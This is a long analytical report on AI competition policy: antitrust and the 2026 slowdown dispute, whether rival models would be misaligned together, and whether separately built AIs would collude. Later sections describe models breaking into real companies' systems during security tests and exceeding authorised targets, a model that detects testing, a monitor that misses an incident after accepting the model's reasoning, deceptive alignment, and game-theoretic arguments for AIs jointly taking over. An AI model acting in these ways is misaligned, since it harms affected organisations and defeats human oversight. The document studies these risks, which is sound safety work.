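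Developers also compete for staff. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes a "race to the top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). When recruits join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits tell them. Amodei has an obvious interest in this account, but the mechanism is plausible, and it requires that recruits can choose between employers.

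Rivals can find faults that a developer has missed or would prefer not to publish. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran safety tests on each other's models and published the results. This required two developers with different methods who were willing to cooperate. If there had been only one developer, it would have had only its own tests, and a regulator would have had no other company to compare it with.

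These pressures work best on faults that customers notice. A hospital will drop a model that misreads scans, but it can't see whether the model has a hidden aim. The American airline industry is an encouraging example of competition under safety rules. After Congress began to end federal control of fares and routes in 1978, price competition became much fiercer, yet the rate of fatal accidents kept falling. Federal safety rules remained in force, so no airline could compete by flying uncertified planes.

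### One project or several

The surest way to stop a race between developers would be to combine them. *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (Hadshar and Davidson, 2024) examines whether Western countries should combine their artificial general intelligence (AGI) projects into one. AGI here means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. A single project would probably need substantial involvement from the US government.

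A single Western project would end the race between Western developers, but its effect on the race with China is uncertain. Pooling computing power might widen the American lead and give the project time for precautions. But China might respond by speeding up, and the project might move slowly because it would be more bureaucratic and would lose the innovation that comes from rival teams.

Security has a similar trade-off. A single project would give spies and hackers fewer places to attack than five companies do. But it would also hold everything worth stealing, so one successful break-in could give a thief the whole Western lead.

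Hadshar and Davidson find it very unclear whether centralising AI development would be good or bad. Their best guess is that it would be harmful on balance, because it would concentrate power. They would rather make either outcome safer than push for a single project.

A single project would also leave people with no comparable system to switch to if its AI turned out to be misaligned. The racing model assumes that a developer without rivals is perfectly careful, so it can't account for this risk or for the danger of relying on one actor's caution, which AI Impacts warned about.

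A competition authority usually faces a narrower question, such as whether five developers may merge into four, or whether five may agree on a safety rule. In 2026, American developers, politicians and lawyers argued over the second question.

### The slowdown dispute of 2026

By June 2026, Anthropic had raised the possibility of a coordinated and verified pause in AI development. Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) warned that antitrust law might prevent one. Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) had raised the same concern about joint safety tests.

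In July, Senators Jim Banks (Republican) and Adam Schiff (Democrat) proposed a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, supported legislation to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence policy bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Congress had not enacted an exemption by mid-September.

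The dispute grew much larger on 12 September, when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that AI had advanced drastically faster since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face also alarmed him. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents that was equally misaligned could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

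Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

The evaluators would help with the problem of secret cheating in the racing model, because they could check whether each developer was keeping its promises. A company can admit evaluators without consulting its rivals, so that step creates no antitrust problem, but an agreement on the rate of progress does. Amodei acknowledged that some coordination would be "legally challenging". Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that he asked the government for "a narrow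 waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably the same day. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or new legislation. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

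Other people distrusted the companies' motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that a commercial race was dangerous but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown agreed among the leading companies could help the one in front keep its lead.

The administration was hostile too. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy". Officials described the companies' request for an exemption as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chair, was also sceptical.

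On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The administration accepted some self-regulation but not a slowdown.

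This kind of accord doesn't protect companies that later make private agreements about the pace of development. In 1940, the Supreme Court ruled that oil companies could not excuse a scheme to raise prices by showing that federal officials had known about it and tacitly approved.

In October, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse" and proposed a way to structure safety talks until Washington showed more leadership. The suspicion is reasonable, since every company in the talks could profit from less competition. But a selfish motive would not make the racing argument wrong. In the model, an agreement to be careful makes each team better off and reduces the danger to everyone else.

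### The lawsuit over the slowdown

Four paying users of chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google sued the companies on 18 September in *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*. They want to represent all such subscribers in the United States. They claim that the companies broke section 1 of the Sherman Act by agreeing to improve their products more slowly, which makes a subscription worth less. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs want triple damages and a court order against the agreement.

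The plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance, and describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They also argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows the companies knew the legal risk, and that Altman's refusal to wait for one shows they intended to go ahead.

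A court would first have to decide whether the companies had an agreement. Each company may lawfully slow its own work, and an executive can praise a rival's essay without promising to follow it. Lehane's statement may help the plaintiffs more because it confirms that the companies were working together, but it doesn't establish what they agreed to do. Joint work on security would be much easier to defend than a joint limit on progress.

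The plaintiffs don't allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake. They may not need to under the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States. The subscribers would still have to show how they lost money, which requires estimating how good the chatbots would have been without the agreement.

The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption, and American law generally protects such lobbying even when rivals do it together. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, shares the fear that AI could escape human control, but thinks private agreements between the companies would make that more likely. A final ruling is probably years away, and until then the prospect of triple damages may discourage developers from holding even harmless safety talks.

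An older case helps explain the distrust of such talks. In 1969, the US Justice Department sued the main American carmakers, alleging that they had used a joint research programme to avoid competing over pollution controls. If one company had introduced a better device, regulators might have required the others to match it. The carmakers settled. Their alleged agreement slowed a safety technology, whereas the AI developers proposed to slow capabilities so that safety research could catch up. A court or regulator would need to see the terms of an AI agreement to know whether it slowed capabilities or safety work.

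### Guidance instead of an exemption

For *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts how the law should treat an agreement to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies. The survey was informal and quoted only a handful of answers, so it is better evidence of the range of expert opinion than of the exact balance.

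Several respondents thought existing law could already distinguish useful safety work from cartels. One said that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another objected to asking agencies or courts to weigh safety against competition, because they lack the expertise and the Supreme Court's *Professional Engineers* decision may forbid it. That respondent still preferred guidance to a statute, because agencies can change guidance more easily as technology changes. A respondent who was open to an exemption worried that explicit coordination without a special rule would become a slippery slope.

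A company can submit a specific plan to the Justice Department and request a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The FTC issues similar advisory opinions. In 2000, the Justice Department gave a favourable answer to a research organisation for electricity companies that wanted to exchange information about cyberattacks. AI developers could ask about a plan to warn one another when a model escapes from a test. The review need not be slow, since in 2020 the two agencies promised to answer requests about the pandemic within seven days of receiving the necessary information.

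The department can change its mind after issuing a favourable letter, and the letter doesn't stop private plaintiffs such as the *Buist* subscribers from suing. General guidance has the same limits, but it would also apply to companies that haven't asked for a letter. The agencies haven't replaced the guidelines on cooperation that they withdrew in 2024. Lawfare notes that they could do so without Congress, and could promise to judge good-faith safety research by its effects instead of treating it as automatically illegal.

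Another option is a standard-setting body, in which companies and outside experts agree on common technical rules. For example, it might decide how to test whether a model can deceive its supervisors and let each developer choose how to pass. Courts usually treat such bodies leniently if membership is open and no group controls the vote.

Companies can still use safety standards to shut out competitors. In 1980, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring recruited about 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against allowing plastic pipes in its electrical code. They won by four votes. In 1988, the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the largest of the steel pipe makers. If the leading AI developers dominated a standards body, they could similarly write a test that only their own models were likely to pass.

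Congress can also reduce the legal risk without removing it. Under a 1984 law, companies that register a joint research project pay ordinary rather than triple damages if they lose an antitrust case, and courts must weigh the project's benefits against its harms. In 2015, Congress exempted one narrow activity, sharing information about cyberattacks, from antitrust law. Both laws are better precedents for joint safety research than for an agreement on the pace of progress.

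### Keeping developers separate while they cooperate

Developers can cooperate on many safety measures and remain separate companies, but their models may not remain independent. The table gives rough judgements of the effect on each.

| What developers agree to do | Antitrust risk in the United States | Effect on the independence of their models |
|---|---|---|
| Warn each other about attacks and escapes | Low | Little |
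| Test each other's models | Low, if they don't discuss prices or release plans | Little, unless they all adopt the same fixes |
| Share safety training methods or data | Low to moderate | May give every model the same blind spots |
| Pass a common test before release | Moderate, depending on who writes the test | May lead them to train for the same test |
| Limit how fast their models improve | High | Little directly, but it may protect the leader |
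| Merge into one project | High | Ends it |

Shared safety training is the hardest case. Suppose five developers each have a 10% chance of producing a misaligned model, independently of the others. A shared training method cuts each independent risk to 4%, but has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that misaligns all five models. The chance that at least one model is misaligned falls from 41% to 19%, while the chance that all five are misaligned rises from one in 100,000 to about one in 100. The method is a clear improvement if one misaligned model can cause a catastrophe alone, but it makes things much worse if people mainly need one trustworthy system to fall back on. Antitrust law would probably allow the method in either case.

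Developers could reduce this conflict by sharing what went wrong instead of how to fix it. If one company found that its model had learned to hide mistakes from testers, the others could look for the same fault and correct it with their own methods. They would lose some time repeating the work but be less likely to copy the same flawed solution.

Sharing information about capabilities needs more care. Under the racing model, rivals who know exactly how close they are to one another may take more risks, and exchanging unreleased results or launch dates could be evidence of an illegal agreement. Developers could give the information to independent evaluators instead. But an evaluator who worked inside several companies could pass it between them, and antitrust law also covers agreements that rivals reach through a go-between. Evaluators would need strict confidentiality rules and permission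 to report dangers to a regulator.

The aims conflict most directly over pace. An agreement to slow down can work only if it binds all the leading developers, but that also makes it look like a cartel. Legislation could avoid this problem, because companies can obey a legal speed limit without making an agreement with their rivals. In November, Amodei proposed a law along these lines with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and measures to pace the frontier.

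Such a law could reduce the number of developers. If its tests and audits cost $200 million a year, that would be about 0.6% of the $34 billion development budget in the earlier example but 10% of a $2 billion one. Congress could apply the most expensive duties only to the largest training runs, so that small companies would face them only when they trained models at that scale.

A speed limit at the frontier would also let slower developers catch up, including those in China unless its government agreed to a similar limit. People would then have a larger number of capable replacements if one model proved misaligned. But the leading developers would be closer together, so if Congress later lifted the limit, each would have less time to take precautions than it had before the limit.

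## Whether different AIs would be misaligned together

Developers that share safety training may give all their models the same flaw, but this could also happen without sharing if each developer copies the methods that worked for its rivals. Their AIs may then all be aligned or all be misaligned. If all are misaligned, dividing the economy among them would do little to protect people, because anyone who switched away from one misaligned system would get another.

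### Hubinger's argument

Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developed this argument in 2020. His main claim, as MIRI's newsletter summarised it, was that the first AIs with general human-like abilities will probably be very similar to each other. Researchers had mostly argued about the speed of "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Hubinger wanted them to ask how alike the AIs would be, especially in whether they were aligned. He thought a slow takeoff involving many organisations could easily be "homogeneous", with every organisation's AI aligned or misaligned to about the same degree.

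He reasoned in five steps:

1. Training an advanced AI costs far more than running it. A developer that has trained one can run many copies, and will fine-tune them for new jobs instead of starting again.
2. Most other organisations will buy or license the first advanced AI, because building a rival would cost too much.
3. Those that do build a rival, such as a government that distrusts foreign AI, will copy the method that worked, because a failed training run is so expensive.
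4. Developers will use each generation of AI to help build the next, or will at least reuse its training methods, so alignment or misalignment will carry over.
5. Reckless newcomers will eventually be able to afford an AI as good as the first advanced one, but by then the leading AIs will be too far ahead for the newcomers' systems to threaten human survival.

The second step is less plausible now than when it was written, since the OECD counted 47 developers of language models in April 2026. The fifth step also looks doubtful while open-weight models are only a few months behind the leading ones. The third step remains more plausible, and it matters most for fragmentation because it applies even to separate companies that train their models from scratch. Dung and Mai describe a standard method in which developers train a model on a huge amount of text, fine-tune it on examples of good answers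 and then adjust it using feedback.

If the five steps are right, people are unlikely to face a mixture of aligned and misaligned AIs, so they couldn't rely on aligned AIs to help them against misaligned ones. The outcome would depend almost entirely on whether the first advanced AI was aligned.

People might also get no warning. Hubinger was thinking of deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves well in training only because it is waiting for a chance to pursue other aims. If several deceptive AIs had different aims, one that expected its developer to replace it might act too early, fail and reveal the problem. If they all had the same aims, an AI would lose little by being replaced, since its successor would share them. They could all wait until they were strong enough to succeed together.

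### The objections and Hubinger's replies

Other researchers disputed most of this in the discussion that followed. One asked what would be homogeneous, since developers might use the same algorithms but fine-tune their models on very different data, and alignment might depend on the fine-tuning. Hubinger replied that fine-tuning matters only until a model is general enough to do every job. After that, he argued, further fine-tuning only specifies which job to do, and a model that has some other aim will keep that aim.

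Later evidence counts against this reply. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code, and the models began to behave badly in many unrelated areas. This effect, called emergent misalignment, shows that a small amount of late training can change a model's alignment. Two companies could therefore start with the same aligned model and end up with one aligned and one misaligned version.

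A second objection was that a rival might copy the first developer's AI but skimp on safety training, producing a mix of aligned and misaligned systems. Hubinger thought any developer would care about alignment and would find it easiest and safest to copy what others had done. His argument is less convincing if safety training slows a developer down in a race.

The critics also asked why misaligned AIs should share the same goals, even if they were all misaligned. Training that goes wrong might produce more or less random goals. Hubinger gave four reasons to expect similar ones:

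- Exact copies of an AI have the same goals.
- A misaligned AI that helps to build its successor can pass its goals on.
- Fine-tuning mostly preserves the goals a model already has.
- Similar training favours similar mistakes. It tends to produce a simpler substitute for what the developer wanted, and the same process will usually find the same substitute.

Only the last reason applies to rivals that train separate models without AI help. For example, two developers that reward their models for pleasing users might both get models that seek approval above all. If the models' goals differed, people would still have no trustworthy AI to switch to, but the misaligned AIs might work together less easily.

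*Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2020) gives the last reason some support. The researchers trained networks on different samples of the same data and found that, as the networks got larger, the differences between their predictions first grew and then shrank. But these were small networks that labelled images, and nobody knows how much variation would make one AI aligned and another misaligned. Frontier developers also create much of their own training data, which could give their models different values.

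Finally, critics argued that people could learn from early failures and correct the next generation, which would break the pattern in step 4. Hubinger answered that organisations often copy methods with known safety problems, and that deceptive AIs might not reveal any problem until it was too late.

The two sides partly disagreed about what counts as a warning. Hubinger meant a model in use that causes obvious harm while trying to avoid detection. His main critic also counted faults developers find in the laboratory, because these could persuade experts. The critic expected plenty of warnings if abilities rose without sudden jumps and nobody had solved the problem in time. The critic gave a 60% chance to a major warning, such as an AI secretly planning and carrying out the destruction of a building, and a 20% chance to a failed attempt to take over the world.

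### The break-ins of 2026

In 2026, several developers disclosed that their models had entered real organisations' computer systems during security tests. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases involving Claude models, and the company later found a fourth. Meta then reported that one of its models had hacked another company, according to CTV News. Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, according to the programmer and blogger Willison (2026).

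Four developers' models had the same fault, but this is weaker evidence for Hubinger than it looks, because one testing company, Irregular, ran the tests in which the Claude, Meta and Gemini cases occurred. In the Claude cases, the instructions said the model was in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it connected. In one exercise, the imaginary target had the same name as a real company's website. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says this exercise affected a few of its customers. A spokesperson told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that three of the incidents were "the exact same evaluation-environment issue".

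The shared set-up gave models from different developers the same opportunity and the same false information, but it doesn't fully explain why they went ahead, because a model could have stopped when it saw signs that its target was real.

Even so, the fact that each developer had at least one incident is weak evidence of how similar their models are. Irregular says that models considered attacking the real company in only a small fraction of cases. If each developer's model attacked a real target in one run out of 1,000, independently of the others, and each developer did 5,000 runs, the chance that all four would have at least one incident is about 97%. A better test of Hubinger's argument would compare how often each developer's model attacked, and in which exercises.

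Models from at least two developers have also been reckless when no connection was left open by mistake. Anthropic points out that OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated environment before they reached Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after the testers deliberately gave it access.

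That recklessness may come from similar training, since developers reward models for finishing hard tasks. Anthropic investigated a related fault, interpreting evidence in whatever way justified carrying on, and found no single cause. The fault appeared in some training runs but did not become more common as training went on.

### Differences between one developer's models

The three Claude models in the first cases reacted differently. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise and attacked it anyway. Mythos 5 kept concluding that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it wasn't. An unreleased research model stopped once it realised that its target was real. In July, Anthropic treated this last case as a hopeful sign about newer models. It was less hopeful in September, because the research model usually continued the attack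 when researchers restarted it from earlier points in the same exercise.

Anthropic also recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In a different test based on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and that its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did.

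These results support the critics who thought developers could correct one generation's faults in the next. But the improvement may be smaller than it looks. Transformer, a newsletter about AI, reports that Astra can detect when it is being tested, which makes it hard to know whether it is safe or only behaves safely during tests.

If the improvement is real, alignment does not simply carry over from one generation to the next, as step 4 assumes. Two companies' models could differ at least as much as one company's successive models do. But each test compared models from a single developer, so the tests don't show how much rivals' models differ.

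Anthropic found that its Claude models had not tried to hide what they did in the break-ins, so these were not the kind of warning that Hubinger doubted people would get. A model that hides its aims might be harder to catch in future. According to Transformer, Astra relies less than earlier models on written reasoning, which developers read for signs of misalignment. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said the company's safety strategy depends on this kind of monitoring and that nothing can yet replace it.

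### Hidden traits that pass between related models

Distillation can spread a teacher model's visible mistakes to its students, along with traits that nobody can see in the training data, as Cloud, Le and colleagues showed in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained a second copy of the original model on those lists, which never mentioned owls. The second copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

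Misalignment spread the same way. Students of a misaligned teacher model gave harmful answers to ordinary questions nearly 10% of the time, even though the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student had different base models, except with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly began training with the same parameters. Cloud and colleagues also proved a result that helps explain why. If two networks start with the same parameters and one then changes slightly, training the other to imitate its outputs on any subject moves the other's parameters in a similar direction. In networks that started differently, the parameters don't correspond, so imitation has no such effect.

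Fragmentation is more likely to prevent shared misalignment between model lineages than within one. A regulator couldn't ensure that fifty fine-tuned versions of one model were independent by inspecting the data passed between them, because harmful data might look harmless.

Using different base models doesn't completely prevent traits from spreading between AIs. In *Subliminal Learning Across Models* (2025), Draganov, Dur and colleagues used ordinary text instead of numbers and passed on a liking for subjects such as New York City to models from other families, even though they had removed direct mentions of the subject. Ordinary text can probably carry a slant in its meaning that any language model can learn, whatever its starting parameters. But a liking for a city is much simpler than a hidden plan, and nobody has shown that a complex aim can spread between unrelated models this way.

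Misaligned reasoning can also mislead another AI without any training. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor accepted the model's reasoning that the target was simulated. A monitor from another developer might make the same mistake if it relied on the model's explanation.

### Safety methods that fail in the same conditions

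Dung and Mai compared seven alignment methods and judged which of seven general conditions could make each one fail. The table gives their ratings for five of the methods and six of the conditions:

- **Human feedback** rewards answers that people prefer.
- **AI feedback** has another AI judge the answers using written principles.
- **Debate** has two AIs argue opposite sides in front of a human judge.
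- **Representation engineering** finds patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to traits such as honesty, and adjusts them.
- **Scientist AI**, a proposal by Bengio and colleagues, is a system that explains the world and answers questions but doesn't pursue goals.

| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
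| The model learns to deceive early in training | May fail | May fail | Holds | May fail | Holds |
| Narrow fine-tuning causes broad misalignment | May fail | May fail | May fail | Holds | Holds |
| Judging an answer is about as hard as producing it | May fail | May fail | May fail | Holds | Holds |
| Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations | May fail | May fail | May fail | May fail | Holds |
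| Abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | May fail | May fail | May fail | Holds | Unclear |
| Developers won't accept extra cost or lower performance | Holds | Holds | Unclear | Holds | May fail |

These ratings are the researchers' tentative judgements, and some are inconsistent. For iterated amplification, a method not in the table above, the researchers rate deception as not a problem in the paper's table but write in its text that it may be one.

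Dung and Mai asked whether several methods could protect one AI, but their analysis also applies to several developers that each use one method. Competing developers have good reason to use human and AI feedback, which are cheap and fit the standard training process, but both methods may fail under all of the first five conditions. For instance, if deception emerged early in training, every developer that relied on feedback would be at risk at the same time.

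A condition that could misalign every developer's model might misalign only some of them. Suppose five developers use the same method and a condition arises that can defeat it. If each model then has a 50% chance of becoming misaligned, depending on details of its own training, the chance that all five do is only about 3%. If each has a 95% chance, it is 77%. Hubinger's argument holds only if the real situation is close to the second case. The large differences between successive models from OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that the details of training matter, at least for the faults that developers can currently measure.

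### Different training methods

The remedy for shared misalignment is to train AIs in different ways. One developer might use debate and another representation engineering. By Dung and Mai's ratings, the AI trained with debate would be less exposed to early deception, and the other would be less exposed to sudden jumps in ability and to harmful fine-tuning. Both AIs could still fail if good behaviour in training didn't carry over to new situations.

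Having different owners is neither necessary nor sufficient to make AIs less likely to be misaligned together. A single company could train two models by different methods, much as the Manhattan Project developed two designs of atomic bomb because its scientists weren't sure which would work. If five companies all used the standard training method, they would all be depending on that method to work.

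Competition may discourage the differences between AIs that would help safety most. In Dung and Mai's analysis, Scientist AI avoids most of the failures shared by methods that sacrifice less capability, but it would probably be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future. A company that adopted it would risk falling behind. A market-share limit could keep that company in business by reserving customers for it, but the company could serve those customers just as well with standard training methods, so it would have no reason to try anything else.

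A model-diversity rule could directly address how developers train models to behave well. The regulator's records of each model's ancestry would also have to cover this training, who or what judged the model's answers, and which other models supplied data. For a critical service, the regulator could then favour a second model whose safety did not depend on the same assumptions as the first. It would still need to test both models, since an unusual method may be worse.

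Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects may be better placed than companies to pursue the expensive methods, because they don't face the same commercial pressure. A public laboratory that used the standard methods on a smaller budget would produce a weaker model with many of the same likely flaws. A different method might also produce a weaker model, but that model would be more likely to remain trustworthy when the others failed.

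## Whether different AIs would cooperate against people

Training AIs by different methods may give them different aims, but AIs with different aims can still work together. Premise 4 of the safety argument is that separately built systems would not combine against people. Collusion here means cooperation between AI systems against the interests of the people they serve, whether or not the systems communicate. A misaligned AI that runs a fifth of the economy probably can't take over alone, but it might succeed if the AIs running the rest helped it or didn't report what it was doing.

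### Drexler's case for checks among AIs

Eric Drexler also argued in his 2019 report, which Hanson defended, that people can prevent collusion by choosing how to arrange their AIs. To get trustworthy answers from AIs that nobody trusted individually, he proposed that several different AIs suggest plans, others look for faults in them, and people decide. His *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) restates the argument and lists the conditions that matter.

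| | Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if |
|---|---|---|
| Number of AIs | There are few | There are many |
| One AI refuses | The others can succeed without it | The whole plan fails |
| Histories and goals | They are similar | They differ, or the AIs have opposed tasks |
| Communication | Any AI can reach any other | Information passes through a few controlled channels |
| Decisions | AIs decide repeatedly and see what the others did | Each AI decides once and sees little |
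| Knowledge | Every AI knows all of this | AIs know little about their strategic situation |

If ten AIs each review a dangerous plan and any one of them can expose it, the deception works only if all ten stay silent. Drexler thinks engineers would create most of the conditions for this kind of review anyway, because competing proposals and independent critics improve the answers. *High-level hopes for AI alignment* lists a similar system of checks and balances among its hopes, with some AIs supervising and even rewriting others.

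An ordinary competitive market meets few of Drexler's conditions. It might have five frontier developers, whose models were trained on much of the same text and interact constantly. A share limit could add a developer or two, and a model-diversity rule could make the models less alike, but neither would restrict communication or give the AIs opposed tasks. Drexler's argument therefore supports a designed system of checks, such as the grid operator's separate checking model, more than it supports antitrust.

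### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, disputed Drexler's argument in an online discussion in 2022. He thought that if 20 AIs much smarter than any person could all do better by cooperating than by working against one another, it would be arrogant for people to expect to stop them. The AIs might find a strategy that nobody had considered when designing the checks.

AIs wouldn't need to share goals to cooperate against people, because they could divide whatever they won. Each would cooperate if it predicted that the others would, and might make that prediction by working out how they reason. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* compares this to two criminals who agree to say they were at a café. If they know each other well, they can give the police matching details about what they ate without having discussed it. If they know each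 other even better, they may not need to agree on the café beforehand.

According to Yudkowsky, people couldn't join such a bargain because they can't predict a superintelligent AI's reasoning well enough to know whether it would keep its word. If they could, they could make a reliable deal with a single AI and wouldn't need to set AIs against each other.

Drexler answered that he had claimed only that some arrangements resist collusion, and that examples of other arrangements failing don't refute this. He thought critics needed something like a theorem to dismiss the whole approach. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had complained in *On heterogeneous objectives* (2015) that worries about collusion were leading people to reject many promising ways of controlling AI.

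Adam Jermyn, another participant, thought Drexler held critics to too high a standard, because researchers must choose between approaches on the balance of probabilities. Jermyn expected copies of one model to collude and knew of no way to prevent it. In *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies*, Drexler accepts that using copies requires care and suggests that designers should sometimes count them as a single source of information.

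Yudkowsky conceded that people could probably keep fairly weak AIs from cooperating, but he asked what those AIs could do to stop a stronger AI from destroying the world six months later. Drexler replied that the weaker AIs could help people build defences first, by designing equipment, planning, and staging mock attacks to find weaknesses.

Yudkowsky also thought that making AIs police each other was dangerous, because an AI that looks for deception has to learn how other minds work and how they deceive. He would rather use a single AI that thought only about one engineering problem, with an alarm that went off if it began to reason about minds. His objection applies to any AI model that a regulator might require as a check on misalignment.

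### Whether the AIs' interests are opposed

Yudkowsky accepted that two AIs with exactly opposite goals might betray each other. Suppose AIs A and B each want to control the world, and people will switch both off unless they cooperate. If they win, they will toss a coin for control. A values its own control at 1 and both AIs being switched off at 0.

If the two AIs have exactly opposite goals, A values B's control at −1. The coin toss is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0 to A, which is no better than being switched off. If A is indifferent to what B would do with the world, it values B's control at 0, and the coin toss is worth 0.5. Different goals therefore aren't enough to stop the two AIs from cooperating.

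Another participant replied that AIs with different plans for the world are still rivals, because only one can win in the end, and that any alliance would last only until one could defeat the other. Even if that is true, the alliance could remove people from power before it ended.

The same participant thought developers could easily create opposed goals by training one AI to minimise whatever another maximises. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could control an AI's goals that precisely with current training methods. Even an AI whose job is to find another's faults doesn't have exactly opposite goals. If it cared about earning a high score, for instance, it might benefit from a takeover that let it set its own score.

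### Whether some AIs would side with people

If alliances are temporary, people might be able to join one. The participant who expected the AIs to be rivals saw no reason to assume that they would unite against people. With two AIs, people could just as well ally with one against the other. But people would need something to offer. They are useful allies while AIs depend on them for chips and electricity, which is why Cotra's milestone of self-sufficiency is important.

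The participant also expected some of 20 AIs to be at least partly aligned. Suppose two of them want to preserve people, but one wants to remove people's capacity for pleasure and the other wants to increase it. A natural compromise is to leave people as they are. AIs that care about people would have common ground, while the rest would cooperate with one another only out of convenience.

This hope fails if all the AIs are misaligned. Even if some are partly aligned, their coalition might keep people alive but not in charge. The participant who proposed the idea thought it unlikely that people would stay in control and use AIs only as services.

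### Large groups and pairs

One researcher who followed the dispute found Drexler convincing about large, carefully designed groups of AIs, but expected that two unconstrained AIs debating before a human judge would almost certainly collude as they became more capable. Collusion is harder in a large group because every critic has to stay silent.

The same researcher preferred to give AIs tasks in which their cleverness affects how quickly people get an answer but not whether it is right. For example, an AI might suggest schedules for a power grid while an ordinary program checked that none would overload a line. If several AIs colluded, they could waste time, but they couldn't get a schedule that would overload a line past the program.

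Adding more AIs doesn't always make collusion harder. A critic of Drexler pointed out that dictators often keep their inner circle small, because a larger one is more likely to contain enough people for a coup. Drexler replied that defectors make large conspiracies difficult even among humans, and that designers can deliberately make AIs differ from one another much more than people do. These points can both be true, because adding members makes it harder to recruit everyone but gives a small group of plotters more possible partners.

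*Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) predicts that AIs will have better tools for cooperating than people do, and so will cooperate more with each other than with people. It also notes that the US constitution works partly because politicians have limited ability to collude. AIs might keep one another in check under fair rules and still treat people much as an unchecked government treats its citizens.

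### When joining a takeover would pay

A simple calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose *n* AIs could attempt a takeover with probability *q* of success, and would share the winnings equally. An AI values winning everything at 1 and a failed attempt at 0. On the same scale, *r* is the value of staying loyal or reporting the others. Joining pays only if:

*q*/*n* > *r*

The table gives the value of *q*/*n*. An AI gains by joining if loyalty is worth less to it than the number shown.

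| Chance of success | 2 AIs | 5 AIs | 20 AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.045 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.005 |

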